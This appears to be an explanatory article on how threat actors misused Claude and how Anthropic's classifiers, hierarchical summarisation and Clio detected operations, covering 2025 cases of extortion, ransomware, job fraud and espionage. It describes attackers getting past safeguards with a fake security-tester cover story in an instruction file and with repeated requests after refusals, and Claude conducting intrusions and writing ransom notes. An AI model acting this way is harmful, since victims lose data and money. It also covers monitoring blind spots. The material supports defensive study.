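# Misuse of Claude by threat actors: how operations were detected and how safeguards responded

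## Claude, its rules of use, and how a misuse case runs

Claude is a family of large language models, programs that have learned from huge amounts of text to answer questions, write documents and computer code, and operate other software. Anthropic, an American AI company, develops the models and sells access to them. The older lines, from smallest to largest, are Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Two newer lines, Fable and Mythos, rank above them. Fable is the most capable line on general sale, as Anthropic does not offer Mythos to the general public.

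Some people and groups use Claude to cause harm. Security specialists call them threat actors, and they can be lone activists, criminal gangs, companies or intelligence services. Since April 2025 Anthropic has published accounts of threat actors who used Claude for hacking, propaganda, surveillance, fraud, weapons software and risky biology, and of rival AI companies that covertly collected its answers to train their own models. Investigators used to reconstruct much of this kind of activity afterwards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) points out that weapons programmes came to light through governments, United Nations panels and outside researchers working from recovered hardware and public sources. The company that runs an AI model, by contrast, can sometimes see weapons software as it is being written.

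Most of the evidence comes from six publications:

- 23 April 2025: Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes four cases, among them a political-influence business with more than a hundred social media bots. The title bears the date March 2025, and Anthropic later calls it the March report.
- 27 August 2025: Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) contains ten cases, including data extortion, North Korean job fraud and ransomware for sale.
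- 13 November 2025: Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) covers a single operation, in which a group that Anthropic judged to be Chinese and state-sponsored had Claude do most of the hacking.
- 23 February 2026: Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.
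- June 2026: Anthropic published a study that measured a year of banned accounts.
- 10 September 2026: the misuse report already named, by far the longest, sets out some forty cases that Anthropic dealt with between December 2025 and August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) called it the company's most detailed account so far.

### Three ways to reach Claude

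The simplest way to use Claude is through the chat app, Claude.ai. A person opens a free or paid account, types a request, reads the answer and uses it. They have to do most steps by hand, which slows down anyone who wants thousands of fake posts.

The API (application programming interface) lets a customer's own software send requests to Claude and receive answers, so nobody has to type each request. The software includes an API key, a secret code that Anthropic uses to identify it and bill the customer. Companies build products on the API, so a person may be using Claude inside another company's app without having an Anthropic account. The API appeals to threat actors because they can use it at high volume. Anthropic found that one propagandist in Bangladesh wrote a program that requested invented news from Claude in fixed batches of headlines, stories and picture descriptions.

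Claude Code is a coding tool that runs in a terminal, a text window where programmers type commands to a computer. It works as an agent, which means it pursues a goal over many steps, reading files, writing and running programs, and trying again when something fails. Programmers use it to build software, but an intruder can have it scan a network or sort stolen files. An intruder can also wrap further software around it (known as scaffolding) so that it works for hours with little supervision. Claude Code also reads a file of standing instructions that its user writes. Anthropic reported that in the extortion case of summer 2025, the attacker had filled this file with preferred methods of attack and a cover story about authorised security testing. Actors also combine routes to Claude, and a Russian-speaking malware developer in the same report used all three.

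How a person accesses Claude affects what Anthropic can see. With a chat account, Anthropic can see the conversation and some details about the user, such as an email address and IP address. It can see more of the work in Claude Code, because commands and their results pass through the model. In the 2025 espionage case, Anthropic concluded from the pace of the requests, and from the large amount of data going in and the small amount of text coming out, that Claude was doing the work rather than advising a human who did it.

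Anthropic may see much less when Claude is used through the API. It knows which customer holds the key, but not necessarily who is using it. If a key is stolen, the thief's activity appears under the owner's name. Resellers, who sell access to Claude without permission, put many unrelated users on one account. Anthropic found that one account, which had drafted a grant application for virus research, was part of a relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Some customers also have zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep their requests and answers, so investigators have little to review later. In 2026, a platform for life scientists in countries where Claude is not sold used a service with zero data retention to hide what its users were asking.

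### The rules

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who sends input to Claude, including people who use it through other companies' products. It forbids using Claude to find or exploit weaknesses in a system, or to get past its security controls, without the owner's authorisation. It allows people to test their own systems, or other people's with consent. An attacker and an honest tester can type the same request, which helps explain why the attackers in the extortion and espionage cases of 2025 both posed as legitimate security testers. Anthropic (2025) added the section on hacking, effective 15 September 2025, and cited the risks in its first threat report. It therefore judged the cases of that spring and summer under an earlier version of the policy.

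The weapons rule also covers software for targeting and fire control, the arming of drones, and the evasion of export controls. It forbids altering a biological agent to make it deadlier, more transmissible or harder to treat. The surveillance rule bars tracking people without their consent and identifying content for a government to censor. It also bars building tools for such surveillance, which matters because several actors in 2026 used Claude for software engineering and did the spying themselves. Similarly, the ban on fake personas, fake news outlets and hidden sponsorship includes building the tools behind them. A rule on fraud covers extortion, phishing and scams.

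Other rules protect the platform. A user may not open several accounts to avoid detection, return after a ban, pay with stolen cards, bypass the model's safeguards, resell access, or train another model on Claude's answers without permission. These rules are often easier to apply than the rest because Anthropic does not need to work out what the user meant to do with an answer.

Breaking the policy can lead to anything from a warning to loss of access. The policy also has exceptions. Security and life-science professionals can apply for adjusted safeguards, and Anthropic may agree to different restrictions with certain government customers, so whether a use is allowed can depend on the user as well as the request.

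A separate Supported Regions Policy sets out where Anthropic offers its services, and Anthropic's commercial terms require business customers to follow it. China, Russia and Iran are not supported. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region, wherever it operates. The Decoder listed China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as the countries affected. Anthropic argued that authoritarian governments can legally compel such companies to hand over data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that companies had used subsidiaries abroad to get around the old rule.

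The regional policy lets Anthropic ban accounts in unsupported regions even when the users' intent is unclear. Two researchers in the 2026 report were redesigning toxins and venom molecules, and said their aims were largely medical. The biology classifier (an automatic system that labels requests or answers as harmful or not) let most of the work through, as Anthropic had designed it to. Anthropic banned their accounts for using Claude from an unsupported region, so it did not have to decide whether they meant harm. The same rule applies to people in those regions whose work is harmless.

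### From first signal to publication

A case can begin when a classifier flags a conversation, an investigator finds one while searching, or an outsider sends a tip, as the research project All Eyes on Wagner did about a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. Occasionally a case begins before the actor has used Claude. According to Anthropic, in October 2024 automated checks banned two of the four accounts that a North Korean group had just opened, and the group abandoned the other two without typing a request.

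Serious cases go to the Threat Intelligence team, the investigators within Anthropic's Safeguards organisation. They study what the actor asked for, look for the actor's other accounts, and search public sources for traces of the operation. In the espionage case, Anthropic spent ten days after detection mapping the campaign, and the team used Claude to analyse the data.

This leads to an attribution, a judgement of who is behind the operation, often with a stated level of confidence. In the 2026 report, Anthropic tied one influence campaign to officials of the United Arab Emirates with high confidence. It had only low confidence that whoever was recruiting informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than the agency itself. The evidence can be mundane. The people behind three Iranian propaganda operations used VPNs, which disguise a user's location,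 but told Claude where they were and which institution employed them. Anthropic does not publish the underlying conversations in full, so outsiders can rarely check an attribution unless the operation also left traces elsewhere.

Anthropic can ban an account before it finishes investigating or identifies the organisation involved. In the espionage case, it closed accounts as it found them, while the investigation continued. It also banned the user behind a Chinese anti-torpedo project, although it could not name the organisation.

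Next, the investigators use what they learned to improve the safeguards, meaning everything that prevents or limits misuse, from the model's trained refusals to filters and access rules. Sometimes the reports describe a specific change. Anthropic developed a classifier for that type of activity after the extortion case, and introduced new methods for detecting malware on its platform after the ransomware case (Anthropic, 2025). More often the reports mention improved detection without giving figures, so outsiders cannot test the claim. Anthropic also shares indicators with companies and authorities. These are technical traces, such as domains and network addresses, that others can use to recognise the operation. In some cases Anthropic also alerts the victims.

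Publication is the last step and can come long after detection. Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign about two months after detecting it. In September 2025, it noticed a network of fake news sites covering the Democratic Republic of Congo, which it described publicly a year later.

### GTG numbers

Anthropic labels most of the actors in its recent reports with a number such as GTG-1002, where GTG stands for Generative Threat Group. The number lets investigators refer to an actor consistently even if they don't know who the actor is. The five biology cases of 2026 have no numbers.

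The GTG numbers had four digits in 2025 and have five in 2026, which can make it hard to follow one actor across reports. The espionage group GTG-1002 seems to be the GTG-10002 that the 2026 report mentions as previously reported. That report does not explain the digits, but they look systematic. Every number that begins with 1 belongs to an actor placed in China, those that begin with 2 belong to actors in Russia, and those that begin with 3 belong to actors in Iran. The weapons cases have 7 as the second digit. Other researchers have begun to use the labels. Malpedia, an online malware catalogue hosted by the German research organisation Fraunhofer, files Anthropic's reports under them.

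### What "disrupted" means

Anthropic says of nearly every case that it "disrupted" the operation. In the weapons cases, it defines this as banning every account it could link to the actor, which it says shut down the whole operation. Anthropic can vouch for bans on its own platform, but its claim about the shutdown holds only if "operation" means the actor's use of Claude. One of the four cases under this definition involves a cell in Yemen developing guided rockets. By Anthropic's own account, the cell had already built a simulation toolkit that runs offline and does not need Claude.

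The effect of a ban depends on how the actor was using Claude. An actor who relies on it to write every post or every message to a victim has to stop until they find new accounts or another model, but a ban doesn't remove software that Claude has already helped write. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a phone-surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, and the platform runs on local machines with other models. Anthropic acknowledged that closing the account ended the design work but didn't affect the deployed system, a point The Next Web also highlighted. In another case, Anthropic closed the accounts behind the life scientists' platform in May 2026, and the operator had access again within days. "Disrupted" is therefore safest read as meaning only that Anthropic closed the accounts it had found.

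### Limits of the record

Anthropic noted in the espionage report that it sees only what passes through Claude. If an actor plans with one company's model, writes malware with another's and carries out the break-in by hand, Anthropic sees only part of the operation. In influence operations, it cannot see what happens after the posts are published, so it relies on public research and data from other platforms to learn whether anyone read them. Some evidence of success comes only from the actors. For example, the dashboards of a Turkish firm's election-manipulation platform, which targeted Malaysia, recorded engagement in the millions for one official's account, but Anthropic could not verify the figure.

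The other limit is how the cases were selected. Anthropic writes that the 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. In April 2025 it had described its cases as representative of broader patterns, so comparing its first report with its latest is unreliable. Counts of cases by country or type of crime are a poor guide to how common each one is. Anthropic also has an interest in which cases it shows. It campaigns for strong export controls to keep authoritarian states from developing advanced AI, a position it restated when it tightened its regional rules, and actors in China account for a large part of the 2026 report. That is no reason to think the cases are false, but readers cannot tell which comparable cases Anthropic left out, and the reports cannot include operations that nobody noticed.

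## Finding misuse among many conversations, and the first cases of spring 2025

Nearly everyone who talks to Claude is doing something harmless, so finding misuse means searching through a very large amount of ordinary work. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that people were already sending Claude millions of messages a day, far more than a human team could read. Anthropic therefore has software read conversations before people do. Trained refusals and automatic blocking stop some misuse as it happens, while other tools examine conversations afterwards.

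### Classifiers and false alarms

The standard tool is the classifier, which can screen a lot of text with little compute. Anthropic uses classifiers to block requests and to pick out conversations for review.

Tamkin and colleagues looked for the classifiers' weak spots in a sample of 500,000 conversations from autumn 2024. They had a Claude model rate each conversation from 1 to 5 for how worrying it was, grouped the conversations by subject, and compared each group's ratings with how often the classifiers had flagged it. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71 (1 would be a perfect correlation).

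Some of the disagreements were false alarms. The classifiers often flagged requests for help with a CV, perhaps because CVs contain many personal details and one of the rules concerns tracking people. They also flagged harmless programming questions about networks and security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. The comparison treats the rating model as correct, so some of these apparent errors may be the rating model's own.

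Even a much better classifier has trouble when misuse is rare. In an invented example, Claude has 10 million conversations, of which 100 are malicious. The classifier catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

- True flags: 95% of 100 is 95.
- False flags: 0.1% of 9,999,900 is about 10,000.
- Share of flags that are real: 95 out of about 10,095, or 0.94%.

The classifier labels 99.9% of conversations correctly, but more than 99% of its flags are wrong. If Anthropic banned people on a flag alone, it would ban about 105 innocent users for every malicious one (assuming one conversation each). If a reviewer spent five minutes on each flag, reviewing them all would take about 840 hours, or 21 working weeks. Cutting the false alarms to a tenth would raise the share of correct flags to only about 9%.

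Counting flags by account improves the odds far more. Suppose every account in the example has 20 conversations and the 100 malicious ones all belong to five accounts. If false flags fall at random, a harmless account has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of getting three or more. There are 500,000 accounts, so on average fewer than one harmless account would reach three flags, while all five malicious accounts almost certainly would. Reviewers would have five or six accounts to examine instead of 10,000 conversations.

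In practice, though, false flags aren't random. Someone who runs a weekly Dungeons & Dragons game or writes network software for a living may repeatedly set off the same classifier, which makes a harmless account look very suspicious. A person has to read some of the conversations to discover the mistake. A three-flag rule would also miss anyone who does all their harm in one conversation, so a single flag for something very serious still needs review.

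### Summaries of summaries

Counting flags works only if each harmful conversation looks harmful on its own, which is often not the case. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer by clicking and typing. A user who asks it to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. The request is the same in both cases, and the difference shows only in the pattern across many requests.

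Anthropic's answer was hierarchical summarisation, which Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues described in February 2025 in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*. A model first summarises a single request together with Claude's answer. The pair can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, and the summary is only a few hundred. It records what the user seemed to want and whether anything happened in the real world as a result. Hundreds of summaries fit into one prompt, so a model can then read them together, usually all from one user, and report on the overall pattern. It also rates how harmful the pattern is, using guidance with examples for each level of harm, and cites the exchanges that best represent it.

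The rating determines which reports go to a human reviewer. Reviewers read the report, and if they agree that it points to a violation, they also read the cited exchanges and a random sample of others. The random sample is a sensible precaution, because reviewers who read only the cited exchanges would see only the evidence the model had picked.

The method can also find harms that nobody anticipated, which is difficult for a classifier trained on a fixed list. The prompt includes an instruction to report plainly harmful use even if the guidance doesn't mention it. Following this instruction, the model flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the guidance had not explicitly covered.

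Anthropic staff compared the short summaries with the originals and judged 96% of them accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. Sumers and colleagues found the reports on whole accounts highly reliable in practice but published no such figures for them. Those reports involve more inference and are harder to check. When they wrote, the worst behaviour they had seen, apart from that of people testing the system, was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces, so the method had not yet faced much serious misuse of computer control.

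### Clio

Anthropic uses a tool called Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", to detect when many accounts are doing the same thing, which a report on one user can't show. It built Clio partly to learn what people use Claude for and partly for safety work, and now calls it Anthropic Insights.

Clio starts by having a small model describe each conversation in a sentence or two, without names or other personal details. Another program converts each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard method, k-means, then sorts the conversations into groups, and a larger model reads a sample from each group and gives it a title and a short summary. An analyst can browse the groups on a map, or colour them by how often the classifiers flagged their conversations. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing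 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

Anthropic tested Clio on almost 20,000 artificial conversations whose subjects were already known, and it identified the right broad category 94% of the time. On a second set, about harmful subjects, it did so 84% of the time. Anthropic attributed part of the drop to the test data, because the models that wrote it had been evasive about harmful material.

By then, Clio had exposed several networks of accounts. In one, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules by itself, but when staff looked into the accounts, they found a coordinated operation and removed it. Another network used one elaborate prompt across many accounts to start sexual role-play, and some accounts were reselling access to Claude. Clio groups conversations by meaning, so it can catch copies whose wording or format differs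 too much for a simple text search to match.

Clio is much less useful against a lone offender. In the invented example, 100 malicious conversations from a single spam business might form a group that an analyst would notice, but if they came from 100 unrelated people, Clio would scatter them among the harmless conversations they most resembled. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't be relied on to find a single case of extreme misuse or to prove that a type of misuse is absent. They also treat its groups as leads, and at the time of the paper Anthropic did not ban anyone automatically because of them.

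### From one account to the next

Besides reading a suspicious account's conversations, investigators check its email address, means of payment, network address and hours of use, which can all connect it to other accounts. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes an account created with a randomly generated email address, whose operators logged in through the same relay computers as a group of accounts the company had already banned. In another case, thousands of accounts used disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. An overlap with banned accounts is much stronger evidence than any one of the other signals, which proves little because honest people also use disposable addresses and virtual cards.

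Habits can also reveal an actor. The propagandist in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts, but the program behind them always requested batches of the same size and make-up. Anthropic calls such a pattern a behavioural signature and builds detectors for it, hoping to recognise people who return after a ban. Traces outside Claude can help too. Investigators linked about 70 seemingly independent news websites to a single operator because the sites shared one hosting set-up.

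An investigation can be worthwhile even when the safeguards have worked. In May 2026 a biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. Every related exchange was also blocked. But Anthropic's staff were worried because the application placed the work at a military research institute, so they investigated further and found the platform that was giving dozens of life scientists hidden access to Claude.

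### The four cases of April 2025

Anthropic credits classifiers, Clio and hierarchical summarisation jointly for the four cases in its first threat report, without matching each tool to a case. It describes its investigators' work as a safety net for harms that standard detection missed. All four cases show the value of reviewing an account's conversations together, because much of what the actors asked for would look ordinary in a single conversation.

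The commercial influence service was the most elaborate operation. It ran fake accounts on Twitter/X and Facebook for paying clients in several countries. Claude gave each account a consistent personality with its own political leanings, wrote its comments in the right language, and composed prompts for image generators. Claude also decided, based on the client's aims, whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore real people's posts. Anthropic considered this decision-making the newest element, since propagandists had mostly used language models to write text.

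The fake accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral. The operator seems not to have wanted them to, and mostly pushed moderate political views over a long period. The number of accounts engaged is weak evidence of whether anyone changed their mind. Anthropic thought the messages resembled state propaganda but could not confirm a link to any government.

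A second actor, a skilled developer, collected leaked usernames and passwords for internet-connected security cameras and was building tools to get into the devices with them. Claude rewrote the actor's collection software to make it easier to maintain, improved its search functions, and helped process posts from channels where criminals share stolen passwords. Anthropic acknowledged that some of this work is dual use, and a security researcher might ask for the same things. The company judged from the full context that the actor intended to break into other people's cameras. It doesn't know whether the actor succeeded.

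The recruitment fraud was simpler. The scammers posed as hiring managers at real companies and approached job seekers, mainly in Eastern Europe, to get their personal information. They asked Claude to make their clumsy English sound like a native speaker's and to write interview questions and more convincing stories about the jobs. So many honest people ask for help with their English that a classifier that flagged such requests would be useless. Anthropic did not confirm that anyone fell for the scam.

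In the fourth case, a novice with limited coding skills used Claude to build malware. The person started with simple scripts and ended with a full graphical program for producing malicious files that security software would struggle to detect. A second toolkit, for exposing people's private information, grew to include facial recognition and dark web searches. Anthropic took the case as a sign that AI lets beginners do work that used to need an expert. The case is suggestive, but it involves only one person, and Anthropic found no sign that anyone had used the malware. It is also unclear whether the program would have worked against real targets.

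Anthropic banned the accounts in all four cases and used what it learned to improve its detection, though it did not describe any specific change. It saw effects outside Claude only from the influence service. In the other three cases, the evidence shows what people were trying to do and how Claude helped them prepare.

### Who can read the conversations

All of these methods require Anthropic's software, and sometimes its staff, to read what users write. People tell Claude about their health, their work and their employers' secrets, and most of the people a classifier flags have done nothing wrong. According to Tamkin and colleagues, a small number of designated staff may use a secure environment to read conversations flagged for breaking the rules. A few employees can also see conversations for other limited purposes, such as checking that the safety systems work. The same access rules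 apply to the summaries that hierarchical summarisation produces.

Clio, which Anthropic often describes as preserving privacy, has a research version and a safety version. In the research version, staff see only descriptions of groups. Clio drops groups that contain too few accounts, and a model removes any description that still includes private details. The safety version omits both steps, and its results can be traced to individual accounts, as Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* confirms. Anthropic needs to identify accounts in order to ban them, but this means that users' privacy depends on Anthropic's limits on who may see the results, not on anonymity.

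Outside researchers have also challenged the privacy of Clio's research version. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) ran their own copy of Clio on public chats mixed with invented medical conversations, and planted chats designed to make it reveal what a particular person had said. Knowing only the person's age, gender and one symptom, they could extract the medical history in up to 65% of cases, and it was almost always correct. The attack worked on fewer conversations when the collection was larger, and they did not try it on Anthropic's live system.

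Annamalai and colleagues told Anthropic about the attack. Anthropic commented on its feasibility, acknowledged the overall risk, and listed possible remedies such as better filtering and tighter access. The question became more pressing in August 2026, when Anthropic (2026) published results from a pilot in which three outside research groups studied Claude conversations through the tool. The researchers saw only categories and percentages, while the raw data stayed on Anthropic's servers. Auditors from Imperial College London could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not consider an attacker who plants conversations, and they doubt that filters will be enough without a formal mathematical guarantee. They have a point, because people who run large numbers of fake accounts already put huge volumes of text into Claude.

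Anthropic and its customers have also argued over how long Anthropic should keep conversations. Zero data retention leaves little to monitor afterwards, and Clio excludes trusted organisations that have such agreements. The chikungunya request would normally have gone through a service with zero data retention, so Anthropic may have been lucky to see it. After the bans, the platform's users kept reaching Claude through other companies with the same arrangement.

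In June 2026 Anthropic tightened the rule for its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by setting a default minimum of 30 days' retention, including when customers use them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, from the research and advisory firm Forrester, noted that the rule overrode agreements with some customers who had chosen Claude on the understanding that Anthropic would keep nothing. Forrester also objected that Anthropic alone decides what counts as acceptable risk, with no real public oversight.

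According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI was testing an alternative that looks for misuse across related conversations and sends the company a narrow safety signal, while keeping zero data retention in place. Soon afterwards, Anthropic relaxed its own retention rule, less than three months after introducing it. Anthropic's help page still lists retention as the standard policy for the Fable models, so the headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change. Organisations that have difficulty with the policy will be able to store the monitoring data in cloud systems they control, under a scheme that Anthropic is introducing in phases from autumn 2026.

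Both companies are trying to detect misuse without accumulating their customers' confidential information. This is difficult because staff still have to investigate after an alarm. In the chikungunya case, they also needed the application's description of where the work would take place, which a narrow safety signal might not have included.

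## Summer 2025: extortion, job fraud and ransomware

In the main case in its August 2025 report, Anthropic found that a criminal, labelled GTG-2002, had used Claude Code to break into organisations' networks, steal their data and prepare the blackmail that followed. Claude itself had not broken into anything in the spring cases. The attacker targeted at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. According to Gizmodo, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team, said the attacker appeared to be one person outside the United States.

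Anthropic called the method "vibe hacking", after "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in everyday language and a model writes the code.

### What Claude did and what the criminal decided

The criminal began by filling Claude Code's file of standing instructions with attack methods, a checklist for each new network and rules for choosing targets. Alex Moix, an investigator on the team, said in an Anthropic video that the criminal offered these methods only as suggestions and told Claude to use anything else it knew and keep trying until it succeeded. A transcript of the video is on the data-sharing site Hugging Face.

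The criminal chose victims regardless of sector. According to Moix, they looked for a certain type of VPN gateway (which staff use to reach their employer's network from outside) for which they might have or be able to guess a password. Claude scanned thousands of gateways and sorted the weak ones by country and technology.

Once inside a network, Claude mapped it, identified the most important servers and collected passwords that gave access to more machines. When antivirus software detected one of its tools, Claude disguised the tool or wrote a new one. Claude then copied and sorted the data it found, including bank details, patient records, American social security numbers and export-controlled defence documents.

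The criminal then asked Claude to turn the data into money. GTG-2002 threatened to publish victims' files instead of encrypting them and selling the key, as ordinary ransomware attackers do. Claude wrote a "profit plan" that compared blackmailing the organisation, selling the data to other criminals and blackmailing the people named in the data. Claude found donor records at one church and judged that the church might pay to keep the names and amounts private.

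Claude also used victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes that appeared when their computers started up. Anthropic reports demands of $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, with deadlines of 48 to 72 hours, but says elsewhere in the same report that some exceeded $500,000. It does not say whether anyone paid. The notes and plans shown in the report are simulations created by Anthropic's staff, so readers cannot judge Claude's actual work from them.

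Anthropic's accounts differ on how far Claude ran the operation. Moix described Claude as doing the hands-on work, with occasional nudges from the criminal, and said it moved on to the next victim when it had finished with the last. Klein told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", a remark that OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* repeated. But in November 2025 Anthropic contrasted the case with the more autonomous espionage of GTG-1002, writing that humans had remained "very much in the loop". The descriptions are compatible if the criminal set the goal, supplied the methods and ordered the extortion while Claude chose most of the steps in between. Anthropic has not published enough to show how often the criminal stepped in.

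### The cover story and the response

The criminal got past the safeguards by claiming to be a security tester working under contract. Because the claim was in the instruction file, Claude received it with every request. Claude could not check whether a contract existed, and real testers need the same scans and password checks. Moix said the deception defeated both Claude's trained refusals and the automatic defences behind them. Anthropic could make Claude refuse all such work, but that would also turn away honest testers, and perhaps website owners who want help identifying and removing malware on their servers.

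The criminal's claim to be a tester could explain the break-ins, but not a ransom note or an estimate of what stolen records would sell for on the black market. Anyone who read everything in the account would have seen the contradiction. Yet Anthropic seems to have found the case through ad hoc threat hunting, in which an investigator looks for misuse, rather than through an automated alert. It has not said how long the criminal had been active by then.

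Anthropic banned the accounts as soon as it discovered the operation. It also started work on a classifier for this type of activity and added a second detection method to its routine enforcement. It shared indicators with partners and, according to its announcement of the report, with the authorities. In the video, Klein said the indicators Anthropic shares include IP and email addresses.

Better detection after the event would not have helped these 17 organisations much. Moix thought Claude could get into a system, find the valuable data and remove it before a human analyst could review an alert. Alina Timofeeva, an adviser on cybercrime, similarly argued in the BBC's *AI firm says its technology weaponised by hackers* that defenders must prevent attacks instead of reacting after the harm is done.

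### North Korean remote workers

One way North Korea earns foreign money despite international sanctions is by having its citizens take remote technology jobs at Western companies under false identities. The scheme is older than language models and grew rapidly during the Covid pandemic. The FBI estimates that it earns the regime hundreds of millions of dollars a year for its weapons programmes.

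Anthropic found a large number of these workers using Claude. It started from public reporting about the scheme and found more accounts through private exchanges with other investigators. It then sorted what they used Claude for:

- Frontend development, the visible part of websites and apps: 61%
- General programming and scripting: 26%
- Preparing for job interviews: 10%
- Backend development, the part that runs on servers: 3%

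About 80% of the use appeared to come from people who already had jobs. They pasted in their managers' project plans and asked how to begin. They also asked about office small talk, and one asked what the difference was between a muffin and a cupcake.

This activity would be hard for a classifier to detect, because almost any junior programmer might type the same things. In the video on Hugging Face, the investigators said only about 10% of the activity looked suspicious, mostly fake CVs and interview answers. The workers were easier to identify by their network connections, since governments and security companies already track the addresses they use. After the bans, Anthropic therefore improved its tools for collecting such indicators and comparing them with activity on its platform.

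Anthropic also concluded that these workers cannot do their jobs without Claude. North Korea used to train them for years at elite universities, which limited how many it could send abroad, and Anthropic argues that AI has removed this limit. The evidence that the workers depend on Claude completely is weaker, because people mostly ask it about what they find difficult or tedious, which makes them look less able than they are. Klein said some of the workers were considered high performers, and that several people may share one job. Anthropic's report relied on public reporting for the workers' success at Fortune 500 companies.

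Geoff White, who co-presents a BBC podcast about North Korean hackers, told the BBC that AI can help the workers get past the technical and cultural barriers to being hired. He also said AI wasn't yet creating entirely new waves of crime.

Members of a different North Korean group pose as employers instead. In a campaign known as Contagious Interview, they send software developers coding tests that contain malware. Anthropic's automated checks shut this group out in October 2024, after it connected through addresses and domains that Google and the security company Silent Push had already linked to North Korea. Of the ten cases in the August report, this is the only one that Anthropic stopped before the actor had typed anything. The campaign continued without Claude, and outside researchers have since counted more than 140 victims.

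### Malware makers and an espionage campaign

The ransomware seller, GTG-5004, was based in Britain and had advertised on criminal dark web forums since at least January 2025. The basic ransomware cost $400. A full kit with a control panel for managing victims cost $800, and a tool for hiding malicious programs from security software cost $1,200. The adverts claimed the products were for education and research.

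Anthropic judged that the ransomware was capable, but that the seller could not have written the difficult parts, such as the encryption, without Claude. According to Moix, Claude refused many of the requests, but the seller persisted until Claude wrote the code. Investigators later established the code's purpose by matching the forum adverts to the activity on Anthropic's platform. Anthropic banned the account, alerted partners and introduced ways to detect people uploading, changing or generating malware. According to Anthropic's announcement, the seller sold the packages to other criminals, but Anthropic identified no buyers and reported no victims.

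Anthropic also labeled a second malware developer, a Russian speaker, "no-code", although it credited this person with strong knowledge of how Windows works. The developer disguised malware as Zoom or as cryptocurrency trading software. Anthropic found the case with Clio, its tool for grouping similar conversations. Within two hours of Claude writing the code, samples appeared on VirusTotal, a website that checks uploaded files with many antivirus programs. The uploads came from Russia, Ukraine and Britain, so the malware may already have been reaching people, but malware authors also sometimes upload their own files to see whether antivirus programs catch them.

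The actor who targeted Vietnam was even more skilled. The actor used Claude against the country's critical infrastructure for nine months, and appears to have broken into major telecommunications companies, government databases and agricultural management systems. Anthropic judged from the language, methods and choice of targets that the actor was Chinese, and thought the purpose was probably to collect intelligence.

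Anthropic measured how widely the actor used Claude against ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods from the American non-profit MITRE. The catalogue divides an attack into 14 tactics, or goals, such as gaining entry or stealing passwords, and Claude had helped with 12 of them. It did so as an adviser, programmer and analyst, whereas GTG-2002 had it act on the victims' networks. The number of tactics is therefore a poor guide to how much of an attack Claude carried out. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Anthropic's Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) later questioned whether it is a good guide to risk.

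Threat hunting uncovered this case too. Anthropic responded by adding monitoring, introducing new detection systems and passing intelligence to the authorities, but its account does not mention a ban. The length of the campaign suggests that routine safeguards missed it for months.

### Four fraud services

The remaining cases involve people who sell to or equip other fraudsters. One person on a Russian-language hacking forum showed off a way to use Claude to sort data stolen from people's computers and profile each victim from the websites they visited. A Spanish speaker used Claude Code to maintain an invitation-only shop for stolen credit cards, including the part that tested whether the cards still worked.

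A chatbot on the messaging app Telegram helped romance scammers, who fake affection to get money, write to people in the United States, Japan and Korea. It had more than 10,000 users a month and offered several companies' models, advertising Claude as the emotionally intelligent one. An independent researcher alerted Anthropic to it.

The last service sold synthetic identities, which are invented people with plausible personal details. Anthropic's description of this service repeats its description of the card shop word for word, apparently by mistake, so almost nothing is known about what Claude did for it.

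### Skill and what Claude added

In its announcement, Anthropic concluded from the summer's cases that criminals with few technical skills were now running complex operations that would once have taken years of training. The ransomware seller, the North Korean workers and the novice malware builder from the spring are the best evidence for this.

Most of the other hackers were already skilled. GTG-2002 gave Claude a detailed method of attack, which a beginner could hardly have written without help. Klein told The Verge, as quoted by OODA Loop, that one sophisticated person could now do what used to take a team of them. The report's most serious case therefore shows a competent criminal getting much more done, and provides little evidence about beginners.

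In the ransomware case, Claude seems to have let a person with little skill sell ransomware. Even this is a smaller change than it first appears, because criminals have sold ready-made tools and services to unskilled customers for many years, so someone with $400 and no ability could already buy an attack.

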